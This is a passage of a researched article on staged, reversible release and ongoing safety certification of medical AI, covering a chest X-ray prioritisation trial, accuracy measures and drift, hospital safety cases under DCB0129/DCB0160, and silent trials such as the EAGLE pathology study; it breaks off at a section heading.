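# Staged, reversible release and continuing safety certification of AI in medicine and other high-stakes settings

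## Why a test score does not settle whether an AI system is safe to use

Staged release means putting an AI system into use in steps, each of which extends it to more people or places or gives it more authority. Continuing certification is approval that lasts only as long as new evidence keeps supporting it. Both matter most in high-stakes settings, such as a clinic or a public road, where a wrong output can cause death, injury or another serious loss. Before release, developers usually score a system on a static benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers, away from real use. A good score is useful, but whether patients benefit or are harmed depends on a longer chain of events, most of which the test does not cover.

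### From an X-ray to a patient

One example is qXR, software from the Indian company Qure.ai that reads chest X-rays. According to *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, an evaluation of version 3.2, the company trained the software on about 4 million X-rays labelled by radiologists, roughly two thirds of them from India. For each new image, the software names the abnormalities it detects and gives an estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the X-ray is abnormal.

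The company's products test well. In December 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a narrower one that marks possible nodules, small spots on the lung that are sometimes early cancers. In test results reported with the FDA's clearance letter (2023), the product flagged 94% of scans with a nodule and passed 81% of those without, using scans from 40 American sites. The version on sale in England had also done well in earlier accuracy tests, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside a large English trial.

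*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, the software sent an alert to the reporting list whenever it rated an X-ray abnormal, so that a radiologist could read that image first. On the other days, radiologists read the images in the usual order. They could see the software's markings on every day of the trial, so the trial tested the effect of prioritising images, not whether having the software helps at all.

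Reports came faster with the alerts, in a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but the later steps showed no clear gain. Patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, the detailed scan that follows a suspicious X-ray, with or without the alerts. Many of those scans had nothing to do with the X-ray, but counting only scans within 14 days also gives equal medians, 8 days in both groups. People with lung cancer were diagnosed after 44 days with alerts and 46 without, and neither the stage of the cancer nor the time to treatment differed significantly. The diagnosis comparison is based on 558 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible.

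Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, says in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." The hospitals managed only 172 same-day CT scans in the whole trial. In an earlier, far smaller study with 49 cancers, members of the same team roughly halved the time to diagnosis, from 63 days to 32, by rearranging the department's work so that a radiographer read each X-ray at once and sent suspicious cases straight to CT.

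Several steps lie between an image and a longer life: the input, the output, the clinician's response, the treatment and the outcome. A benchmark measures the output well, but it represents the input less well than it appears to, because a test set contains only cases with a known answer. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for structural heart disease in an ECG, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers can check the software only on patients who also had an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that costs about twenty times as much and that doctors order for a selected few. To find missed cases, however, the software would have to be run on everyone with an ECG, a different and probably healthier population.

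Some tests also measure how well clinicians perform with the software. The FDA file on the nodule product includes a study in which doctors read the same X-rays with and without the software, and their detection score rose from 0.73 to 0.81. But those doctors were reading old images for a study, with no waiting list. In the English trial, the software and the radiologist disagreed on 30% of X-rays, and when experts re-read 26,505 of these, they found nothing to act on in 21,511. Woznitza and colleagues worry that readers who see so many false alarms will stop trusting the true ones, although radiologists told them that they could dismiss most false alarms quickly. The software also flagged the X-rays of 53 people with cancer that the radiologist had reported as normal. These people waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for those whose X-ray both had marked abnormal.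 The researchers know of only a few clear reporting errors in this group, and some of the flags may have pointed at something other than the cancer. A benchmark of X-rays contains no information about treatment or outcome.

Software can also be more useful in practice than its test score suggests. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The software caught 7 to 8% fewer bleeds in clinical use than in benchmark settings, but the time from a patient's arrival to a treatment decision fell from 92 minutes to 68. Most of the studies of commercial products looked back at existing records, so other changes in the same hospitals may explain part of the improvement. An alert plausibly helps more when treatment is urgent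 and a team is ready to act.

### What the accuracy numbers measure

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and is the number a doctor most needs when looking at an alert. Invented counts for one system at two sites show how the three measures can diverge.

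| | Chest clinic: 200 of 1,000 patients ill | Family doctors: 10 of 1,000 patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 180 | 9 |
| Ill, missed | 20 | 1 |
| Healthy, flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Healthy, passed | 720 | 891 |
| Sensitivity | 180/200 = 90% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Specificity | 720/800 = 90% | 891/990 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 9/108 = 8% |

The software is identical in both columns. What differs is the prevalence, the share *p* of patients who have the disease, and predictive value depends on it directly:

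$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

When a disease is rare, even a small error rate among the many healthy people can produce more false alarms than correct ones. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* (2026) describes software that looks for a blood cancer in ordinary laboratory results. Among the study's patients, 48% of whom had the cancer, 93% of the software's flags were correct. The researchers projected that this share would fall to 43% in a general blood clinic, where about 5% of patients have the cancer, and to 13% in the general population, at a prevalence of 1%. In the English X-ray trial, only 0.6% of X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung cancer.

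Developers most often quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1; the nodule product got 0.945. Because the AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can be excellent even when the probabilities are useless. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but the model would then steer even a woman at extreme risk away from advanced surgery. They conclude that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful.

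Somebody also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, and that choice depends on what staff can do about the alerts. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes showing clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital a table of options before they decide. In its made-up example, one threshold catches 154 of 205 true cases and produces 494 alerts in ten months. A stricter threshold on the same model, with the same AUROC, catches 39 cases and produces 72 alerts. If each alert leads to a consultation with a scarce specialist, the stricter threshold may be the only workable one, and the model will then miss about four in five cases.

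All of these measures assume a yes-or-no question. A large language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions or draft a clinical note in prose. Before anyone can compute sensitivity for this kind of output, someone has to decide what counts as an error and how serious each error is.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the cases, the data or the practice around a system, and it can make earlier test results misleading even if the software stays the same. Similarly, a satellite navigation device with a ten-year-old map works as it did when it was new, but it can send a driver to a bridge that no longer exists. In medicine, drift can occur when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, or when a shadow on the lung that used to mean one disease now more often means another.

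FDA's *Request for Public Comment*, issued on 30 September 2025, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) reports that the agency wanted to hear about current, practical ways to detect and manage drift, which suggests that it does not regard the problem as solved.

Improvements in care can also cause drift. England is phasing in lung cancer screening for people at high risk. If screening finds cancers before a family doctor orders an X-ray, a smaller share of the remaining X-rays will show one, and the predictive value of a flag will fall for the reason in the table above. In the X-ray trial, 0.38% of patients at the London trust, which has an established screening programme, had lung cancer, against 0.7% at Leicester, which has none. But Nottingham, which started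 a programme in 2023, also had 0.7%, so the trial cannot show that screening caused the gap.

### Clearing a product, adopting it, keeping it

A regulator's decision to clear a medical AI product, a hospital's decision to start using it and the hospital's later decision to keep using it answer different questions, but news stories tend to treat them as one.

The FDA cleared the nodule product by finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, Samsung's Auto Lung Nodule Detection. Roughly, the agency asked whether the new product does the same job about as well, for a stated use. That use was as a second reader that helps a doctor spot nodules, which is a different job from reordering a hospital's reading list. There is also no fixed pass mark. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a broader product from the same company, with an AUROC of 0.893 for lung findings on a different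 set of images, by comparing it with a third company's software (FDA, 2026).

Some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient but leaves the decision to them, does not need FDA clearance. In 2016 Congress removed part of this category from the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so a product like qXR needs clearance. A tool that works from text might qualify if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes this condition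 in full. If a tool is exempt, the hospital's own check may be the first by anyone outside the company.

NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service, advises English hospitals on which to adopt. It reviewed 13 products that read chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer, including qXR and the Samsung product that the FDA had used for comparison. NICE found too little evidence to judge the benefits or risks of any of them, and advised against using them for clinical decisions until there was more. For instance, it wanted evidence of how the software changes the number of people sent for a CT scan, which an accuracy test cannot show.

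Under the same guidance, hospitals that already had the software could keep using it, but only under a proper evaluation and with a clinician reviewing every X-ray. New evidence can change the decision to keep using software even while its clearance stands. Woznitza and colleagues concluded from their trial that hospitals using X-ray software in this setting should leave out the queue-jumping feature. That conclusion does not affect the software's legal right to be on the market. Yan and colleagues expect some models to have a limited life because their performance decays beyond repair or changes in clinical practice make them pointless.

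### Release in steps

Staged release of dangerous things is older than medical AI. Drug developers give a new compound to a few dozen volunteers to look for serious side effects, then to a few hundred patients, then to hundreds or thousands in comparative trials, and they keep collecting reports of harm after approval. Software companies send an update to a small percentage of users, watch for crashes, and then widen the release or withdraw it. Aviation authorities certify a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers and keep monitoring the fleet afterwards, a system known as continued airworthiness. They can order inspections and repairs or ground the type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. Medical AI can borrow the comparison of patients from drug trials, quick reversal from software, and, from aviation, approval that a regulator can suspend.

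Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, propose a four-phase version for hospitals, with written acceptance criteria and a named owner for each move from one phase to the next. Theirs is a design and they have no results from wards yet, but the order they suggest is close to the one that Yan and colleagues describe in Toronto. The decision between two stages, taken against criteria that staff wrote down beforehand, is a gate. Put together, and with the steps for stopping and renewing added, the sequence runs like this:

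1. The hospital and the maker write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in that one place.
2. Staff run a silent trial, in which the system processes live cases while its output stays hidden from the people giving care.
3. A few clinicians or wards start to see the output and act on it, and the hospital widens the group only if the results meet the criteria.
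4. Once the system is in general use, staff keep measuring its performance and what happens to patients, looking for drift and for harm.
5. If a measurement crosses a trigger, a limit that the hospital fixed in advance, someone must investigate, restrict or stop the system. Stopping may mean a rollback to an earlier version or to care without the system, and it works only if staff have a fallback, a way of doing the job when the system is off.
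6. When the maker updates the software, or when the evidence has aged, the regulator and the hospital look again at whether their approval still holds.

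## The safety case for one place of use

Hospitals took the safety case from the nuclear industry. British nuclear operators began writing them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces this history and gives the reasoning behind safety cases. A regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run a plant are better placed to decide how to reach it, and detailed rules go out of date quickly in a fast-changing industry. So the operator has to argue that the plant is acceptably safe, and the regulator judges the argument. Some makers of driverless cars now write safety cases too, under a standard called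 UL 4600.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the claims, evidence and argument in a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, for example that a program misses no more than 2% of cancers on one hospital's slides. Evidence is something a sceptic can inspect, such as test results or a record of breakdowns. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

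A test on slides from a laboratory in another city supports the claim only if that laboratory and the local one cut, stain and scan tissue in much the same way. Nobody can check this assumption unless the people writing the safety case write it down. They also have to state the context: the hospital, patients, staff and software version.

Safety cases sometimes give evidence for a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, fault a published template for AI safety cases for doing this with the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

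Many of the claims come from a hazard log, a table with one row for each hazard. Each row lists the hazard's possible causes, the harm it could do to a patient, the controls that prevent or reduce that harm, and a rating of the remaining risk. Each row becomes a claim that the controls are good enough, and the hospital has to find evidence for it.

### A case for reading prostate biopsies

Published safety cases for medical AI in use are rare. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an English hospital that was trying software from the American company Paige.

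The safety case concentrates on two of the software's three programs, one that detects cancer and one that grades it, and leaves aside the third, which looks for cancer growing along nerves. The detection program marks each scanned tissue slide as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it points to the spot most likely to be cancer and adds a map that fogs out tissue it rates as harmless. The grading program then suggests a Gleason score, a grade for how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, makes the diagnosis and sees these results only after clicking a button.

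The team first drew two maps of the pathway. One follows the tissue from the biopsy through the laboratory and the scanner to the pathologist's report. The other follows the data from computer to computer. The hospital did not want the company's software to have access to patients' identities, so it added a step to the data pathway. The laboratory system removes the identities before a slide goes out, and the hospital matches the result to the patient when it comes back.

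Clinicians, safety engineers and machine-learning specialists then worked through the pathway using five prompt words: omission, commission, early, late and incorrect. For "omission" they identified the hazard that the software passes a slide with cancer as clear, for "commission" a false alarm, and for "late" a delayed result. They dropped "early" because it made no sense here. "Incorrect" led to five more hazards, in which the software correctly finds cancer but gets a detail wrong. It may point to the wrong spot, draw the map too small, too large or in the wrong place, or suggest a Gleason score that the pathologist disagrees with.

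For each of the eight hazards, the team estimated how likely it was and how badly it could hurt a patient, and read the risk off a grid:

| Likelihood | Negligible harm | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Major risk | Major risk |
| Medium | Minor risk | Moderate risk | Moderate risk | Major risk |
| Low | Minor risk | Minor risk | Minor risk | Moderate risk |

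"Significant" harm is death or permanent injury. The hospital has to reduce every major risk. It may leave a moderate risk as it is only if it can show that the benefits outweigh it. The team rated missed cancers as low likelihood and significant harm, which makes them a moderate risk. It rated a late result as a minor risk, because the pathologist can report without the software.

These ratings already allow for the controls. To guard against results coming back to the wrong patient, the laboratory system creates a unique link for each patient, which the pathologist uses to open the result. Another control is the tissue map. In an earlier study without the map, a pathologist correctly called a slide cancerous, then switched to benign because the software, though right about the slide, pointed to a harmless spot. The same error occurred in the hospital's own trial, but there the map also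 covered the real cancer, a 0.6 mm patch, though it wrongly included some healthy tissue.

Jia and colleagues' comparison with the maker's hazard log supports a more modest claim than their conclusion that they found hazards nobody could have identified during development. The maker had already listed wrong grading and measurement as one general hazard, which the team split into four specific ones. The disputed Gleason score became a separate hazard because the two programs run one after the other in the hospital. The three errors in the tissue map come from the British and European version, since the version that the FDA authorised has no map. The clearest local addition is the hazard from removing patients' identities. Even a perfect model would give a patient the wrong answer if the hospital's computers matched a slide to the wrong person. The team judged that the unique link roughly cancelled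 out this danger and left the overall rating unchanged.

The main thing missing from the published case is evidence. All of its lowest-level claims are marked "to be developed", for the hospital's safety team and the wider study to fill in. The ratings are based on the team's experience, without counts of how often each error happened, and two of the seven authors worked for Paige.

*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) later followed the software in three English hospitals, where pathologists used it on 1,049 cases. The researchers excluded 14 of 1,660 cases because the software or its connections failed. This fits the low likelihood that the team had given to late or missing results, although nobody recorded technical faults systematically.

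When a pathologist is unsure, the laboratory can apply an extra stain that helps to tell cancer from its lookalikes. The safety case counts this stain as protection against both missed cancers and false alarms. Browning and colleagues also found that when pathologists used the software, the odds that they ordered the stain fell by half at one hospital and by two thirds at another. In one case, a pathologist saw a tiny doubtful spot and would normally have ordered the stain, but waited for the software's result. The software flagged the spot, which turned out to be a low-grade cancer. Had the software missed it, the pathologist might never have ordered the stain, which would then have given no protection against the software's mistake. Browning and colleagues think that pathologists order fewer stains because they are more certain, and the overall mix of diagnoses did not shift, so there is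 no sign of harm. But the hazard log treats the stain as independent of the software, which is no longer quite true in practice.

### Who signs: DCB0129 and DCB0160

In England, a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered health or care professional, signs off the safety case. Two national standards set out the work, DCB0129 for the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 for the hospital or clinic that puts it into use. Under DCB0129, a maker seeking NHS England's authority to release a product submits a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess its own risks, because the maker cannot know how a particular hospital will integrate the product.

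NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the standards' legal force in 2026. Health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, but this is a weaker obligation than a duty to comply. Parliament has since given NHS England the power to issue binding standards, for health bodies from July 2025 and for IT suppliers from February 2026. These powers do not apply to the 2018 versions, but NHS England expects to use them when it revises the standards.

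That revision is under way. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Before it opened, NHS England held 11 focus groups with makers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the requirements to stay mandatory. They also said that the standards leave out AI, are weak on monitoring after a system goes live, and have too few consequences for organisations that ignore them. In the consultation, NHS England asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices and whether the guidance should extend to AI. A hospital that writes a safety case for diagnostic software today is therefore working to a standard whose coverage of medical devices and AI is still under review.

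### From the ward down to the model

Neither standard explains how a danger to a patient should shape the way engineers train a model. Habli and colleagues at the University of York try to fill that gap with the BIG argument, for "balanced, integrated and grounded", which builds one large safety case from linked smaller ones. The top level is an ethical argument about who gains from the system and who bears the risk. The next level covers the whole system in its setting, including the staff, the other equipment and what happens in conditions the designers did not plan for. The bottom level covers the model itself. For a model with one purpose, the argument covers its training data and tests. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, needs a different argument, about its capabilities and how it responds to attempts to misuse it.

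Their example of a link from top to bottom comes from intensive care. Researchers had trained a model on past patients to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abrupt changes of dose can send blood pressure dangerously up or down. When the York researchers checked for this hazard, the model recommended a large jump in 35% of cases, and doctors had made one in 3% of the same cases. They then added a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises in training:

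$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{old}} + \lambda \max\left(|\Delta V| - 0.75,\; 0\right)$$

Here Δ*V* is the change from the previous dose, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero up to a change of 0.75 and grows beyond it. The model also takes the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended large jumps in 8% of cases, still more than twice the doctors' rate. The test used old records, so nobody knows whether patients would do better. But a reader can trace the steps from the injury to the limit on dose changes, then to a term in the training formula and a test of whether it worked.

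The framework from Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and offers templates for combining them. One type of claim, that a system is safe within tested limits and stops or hands over to a person when it leaves them, suits hospitals well. Lee and colleagues tried the framework on software that a government uses to assess tenders, a very different setting from a hospital ward.

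Their review of 112 earlier studies is at least as useful as the templates. Many authors claimed that a system was "no worse" than some alternative without giving a threshold or establishing that the alternative was safe. Many did not say how recent or independent their evidence was. No more than 10% of the studies linked a claim to monitoring in use, so most included no way to detect that a claim had become false. Lee and colleagues propose that every case state its thresholds, the quality of its evidence and the events that should trigger a reassessment.

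### An alert that arrives too late

The following example applies these demands to one row of a hazard log. The hospital and its numbers are invented. Software estimates from vital signs and blood results whether a patient on a ward is developing sepsis, and sends an alert to the phone of the nurse in charge. The hazard is that by the time the alert reaches someone who can act on it, the best time for treatment has passed. Readings may be entered into the record late, the software may run only at intervals, and the nurse may be busy. The hospital rates the likelihood as medium and the harm as significant, which is a major risk on the grid above, so the software cannot go live without controls.

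The claim is that on six named wards, staff open at least 95% of alerts within 15 minutes of the measurement that triggered them. A supplier would more naturally count from the moment the software produces the alert, but that would leave out an hour's delay if the reading sat on paper first. Habli and colleagues include a requirement that also counts from the event itself, for a satellite system that detects wildfires: the emergency services must learn of a fire within three hours of its start.

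The argument divides up the 15 minutes. Bedside monitors send readings to the record within 2 minutes, and the software scores them within 1 more minute. If nobody opens the alert in the next 7 minutes, it also goes to the doctor on call, who has the last 5 minutes. This assumes that the monitors are working and that somebody is carrying a charged phone.

A silent trial times only the computers' part of the chain, because nobody sees the alerts. To time the human part, the hospital sends out 100 test alerts at random hours, and staff open 97 in time. With only 100 tests, the true share of alerts opened late could still be as high as about 8%. The drill is good enough evidence to start on, but the hospital will need to keep checking the claim.

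The hospital writes down in advance that eight or more late alerts in a week would refute the claim. It expects about 60 alerts a week. If 5% of them are late, that means three in a typical week, and chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one week in a hundred. If the true share of late alerts rose to 15%, about seven weeks in ten would reach that limit.

When that happens, the safety officer withdraws the sign-off the same day. Nurses go back to checking every patient's readings against a scoring chart at fixed hours, as they did before the software, and treat any alert as an extra prompt. In the hazard log, the likelihood that the controls had reduced to low returns to medium, which raises the risk from moderate to major. The software cannot return to its old role until staff have found the cause, fixed it and repeated the drill.

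### The same model in a second hospital

A second hospital buys the same software. The software's accuracy on stored records is unchanged, but the claim about lateness is false at that hospital from the first day.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| How readings reach the record | Monitors send them at once | Nurses write them down and type them in after the round |
| Who receives an alert at night | Nurse in charge, then the doctor on call | One doctor who covers two sites |
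| Test alerts opened within 15 minutes of measurement | 97 of 100 | 11 of 100 |
| Claim that the hospital can defend | Staff open 95% of alerts within 15 minutes | Every patient with an alert is on the list for the next ward round |
| What would refute it | Eight late alerts in a week | One patient missing from the list |
| What happens then | Fixed-hour checks replace reliance on the alert | A doctor reviews every patient on the ward that day |

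Hospital B can still use the software as an aid to the ward round, but not as an alarm. Its staff therefore have to keep watching for sudden decline as before, and the safety case has to include a control that makes sure they do. If the hospital buys connected monitors and changes its night cover, it can adopt Hospital A's claim, but only after running its own drill. The maker's evidence about the model carries over to some extent, but the share of false alarms may differ because sepsis may be rarer on Hospital B's wards.

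Real hospitals differ this much. Of the three in the prostate project, one connected the software to its laboratory system, one connected it to a specimen-tracking system, and one sent each day's images to the cloud. Jia and colleagues warn that pathologists who must move between separate screens may attach a result to the wrong patient, so some ways of connecting the software are more hazardous than others. The benefits also differed. Browning and colleagues found that the average time from receiving a biopsy to reporting it fell by 30 hours at one hospital but did not improve at another, where a second pathologist already re-reported every case before the weekly meeting.

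### Objections

The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. A hospital has paid for the software, the maker wants to sell it, and both can find evidence in favour. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related complaint from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases is bad for clear thinking and that developers should spend the effort on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks from the first design decision onwards. They instead criticise developers who test a finished AI model, find nothing alarming and then write the argument. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

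The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The inquiry also found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and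 the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces.

The Nimrod team had an independent reviewer, the defence company QinetiQ, but that was not enough. A claim with a number attached might have helped more, because an outsider can check it without sharing the team's confidence. In a hospital, the equivalent of assuming the aircraft was "safe anyway" is assuming a product is safe because the regulator has already cleared it. The Ministry kept using safety cases after the inquiry and accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to writing the cases, which Haddon-Cave welcomed.

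The hardest objection to answer is that there is little proof that safety cases reduce harm. Habli and colleagues concede this and write that industries adopt safety cases because they look sensible. Much of the support for safety cases in medical AI also comes from one group of people. Habli co-wrote the prostate case, the BIG argument and the paper with Feakins. He also co-wrote *Changing the patient safety mindset* (Sujan and Habli, 2023), which defends the use of safety cases in health care.

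*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to an independent test. It covers nine British hospital sites where clinical teams wrote safety cases for ordinary care, such as prescribing or shift handovers, without AI. The researchers held 143 interviews and read the teams' 13 cases. The typical case listed 22 hazards, some of which nobody had noticed before, and staff liked having the whole pathway in one document. But the work took scarce time and skill. The teams had to show that each risk was "as low as reasonably practicable", the usual British test, but often could not because the cause lay in staffing or the wider organisation. Some instead used the document to ask their managers for money. Managers then had to choose between spending on a danger the team had predicted and spending on one that had already hurt somebody.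 The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

Those teams were examining care that had to continue while they fixed it. A hospital considering new software is in a better position because it can leave the software switched off if the safety case identifies a hazard that staff cannot control.

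## Silent trials: running the system without acting on its output

A hospital can test much of its safety case before anyone relies on the software. A silent trial hides the output from the people giving care, so patients get the treatment they would have had anyway. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list other names for these trials, including shadow trial and silent evaluation. They point out that the trials can also test data security, alert thresholds and the fit with staff routines.

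### The procedure at one cancer hospital

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Some lung tumours carry a mutation in the EGFR gene, and patients who have it should start on different drugs. Sequencing the tumour's DNA finds the mutation but takes weeks. A rapid test takes about two days, but it misses some mutations and uses up tissue from a tiny biopsy. The trial's software, EAGLE, estimates the chance of a mutation from the microscope slide that pathologists make anyway. The aim was to skip the rapid test whenever that estimate was very high or very low.

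After finishing the model, the team ran it on 765 past cases to set score limits. Samples below a low limit would count as negative, samples above a high limit would count as positive, and the rest would still get the rapid test. The team chose three pairs of limits, from most to least cautious, at which the model and rapid test together did about as well on the past cases as the rapid test alone. They then kept the model and limits fixed. If developers change either during a trial, the results come from a mixture of versions, and the limits will fit the trial's patients better than later patients.

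From May to August 2024, the hospital ran EAGLE on new biopsies as the laboratory logged them. Doctors kept using the rapid test and sequencing, and EAGLE's results were later checked against the sequencing. EAGLE had done worse on samples from metastases, so the main analysis covers only the 197 of 315 samples that came from primary tumours.

On those 197, EAGLE reached an AUROC of 0.890. Its results arrived a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory logged the sample, compared with 49 hours for the rapid test and 435 hours for sequencing. The least cautious limits would have avoided 43% of the rapid tests, as expected from past cases, but the most cautious ones would have avoided only 18% instead of the expected 25%. With the least cautious limits, 96.3% of the samples called negative were truly negative, compared with 95.4% for the rapid test alone in the hospital's earlier records. The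 confidence interval starts at 93.0%, so the trial was too small to rule out that the combination is slightly worse.

The last step is to decide whether to go on, fix the system and repeat the trial, or give up. Campanella and colleagues want to go on to a trial in which EAGLE's results guide treatment. Their figures come from one hospital and one kind of sample. At another American cancer centre, *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* found an AUROC of 0.83 in 1,759 patients. About 40% of the slides came from tumours that had spread, so the fair comparison is with EAGLE's 0.847 on a similar mixture in New York, which is only slightly higher.

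Much of the labour in such a trial goes into the software around the model. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) presents reusable software for pathology, which hospitals in New York and Munich have installed to run the EAGLE model. On a schedule, STEP searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends each slide to the model, stores the result and adds further information when it arrives. It labels every run with a code based partly on the model's version, so it never scores a slide twice with the same version, and a changed version appears as a new run. When the model crashes, STEP records a failed run. Without that record, a system that failed on every fifth slide could look excellent because only the other four would be counted. The three installations show that the software can work in different hospitals, but they do not establish that EAGLE is safe or useful, as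 the developers acknowledge.

### How long to stay silent

The length of a silent trial depends on how quickly the cases that matter arrive and how long the truth takes to follow. Roughly,

$$T \approx \frac{n}{r \times p} + d$$

where *n* is the number of ill patients the hospital needs, *r* the number of patients it sees each week, *p* the share who are ill and *d* the delay before doctors know who was ill. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points either way, *n* has to be about 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 138. For an invented hospital that sees 200 suitable patients a week, the trial could last a month or two years:

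| Condition | Ill patients a week | Time to reach 138 | Wait for the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients, scan the next day | 40 | 3.5 weeks | 1 day | Under 4 weeks |
| 1% of patients, laboratory result in 3 weeks | 2 | 69 weeks | 3 weeks | 72 weeks |
| 20% of patients, outcome within 2 years | 40 | 3.5 weeks | 104 weeks | About 108 weeks |

The time before a prediction can be checked varies widely between silent trials. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes software at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted at admission how long each child with a heart condition would stay. The actual length of stay was known once the child went home, so the team could check predictions for 1,052 admissions month by month over half a year. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes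 a model at Amsterdam UMC that runs silently every morning on that day's cardiology outpatients. It estimates their risk of dying or needing an unplanned hospital stay within two years, so it takes two years to learn the full outcomes for each day's patients.

If a silent trial runs long, the maker may have replaced the model by the time it is certified. The problem is worse for large language models, because the provider may release a new version, the hospital may reword its instructions to the model, and the documents the model draws on may change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) still recommends shadow running for high-risk uses, and clinics in Kenya have run a language-model assistant in shadow mode. A trial of such a system has to freeze the instructions and documents as well as the model, and someone has to read and judge the model's hidden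 output.

### A file format at SickKids

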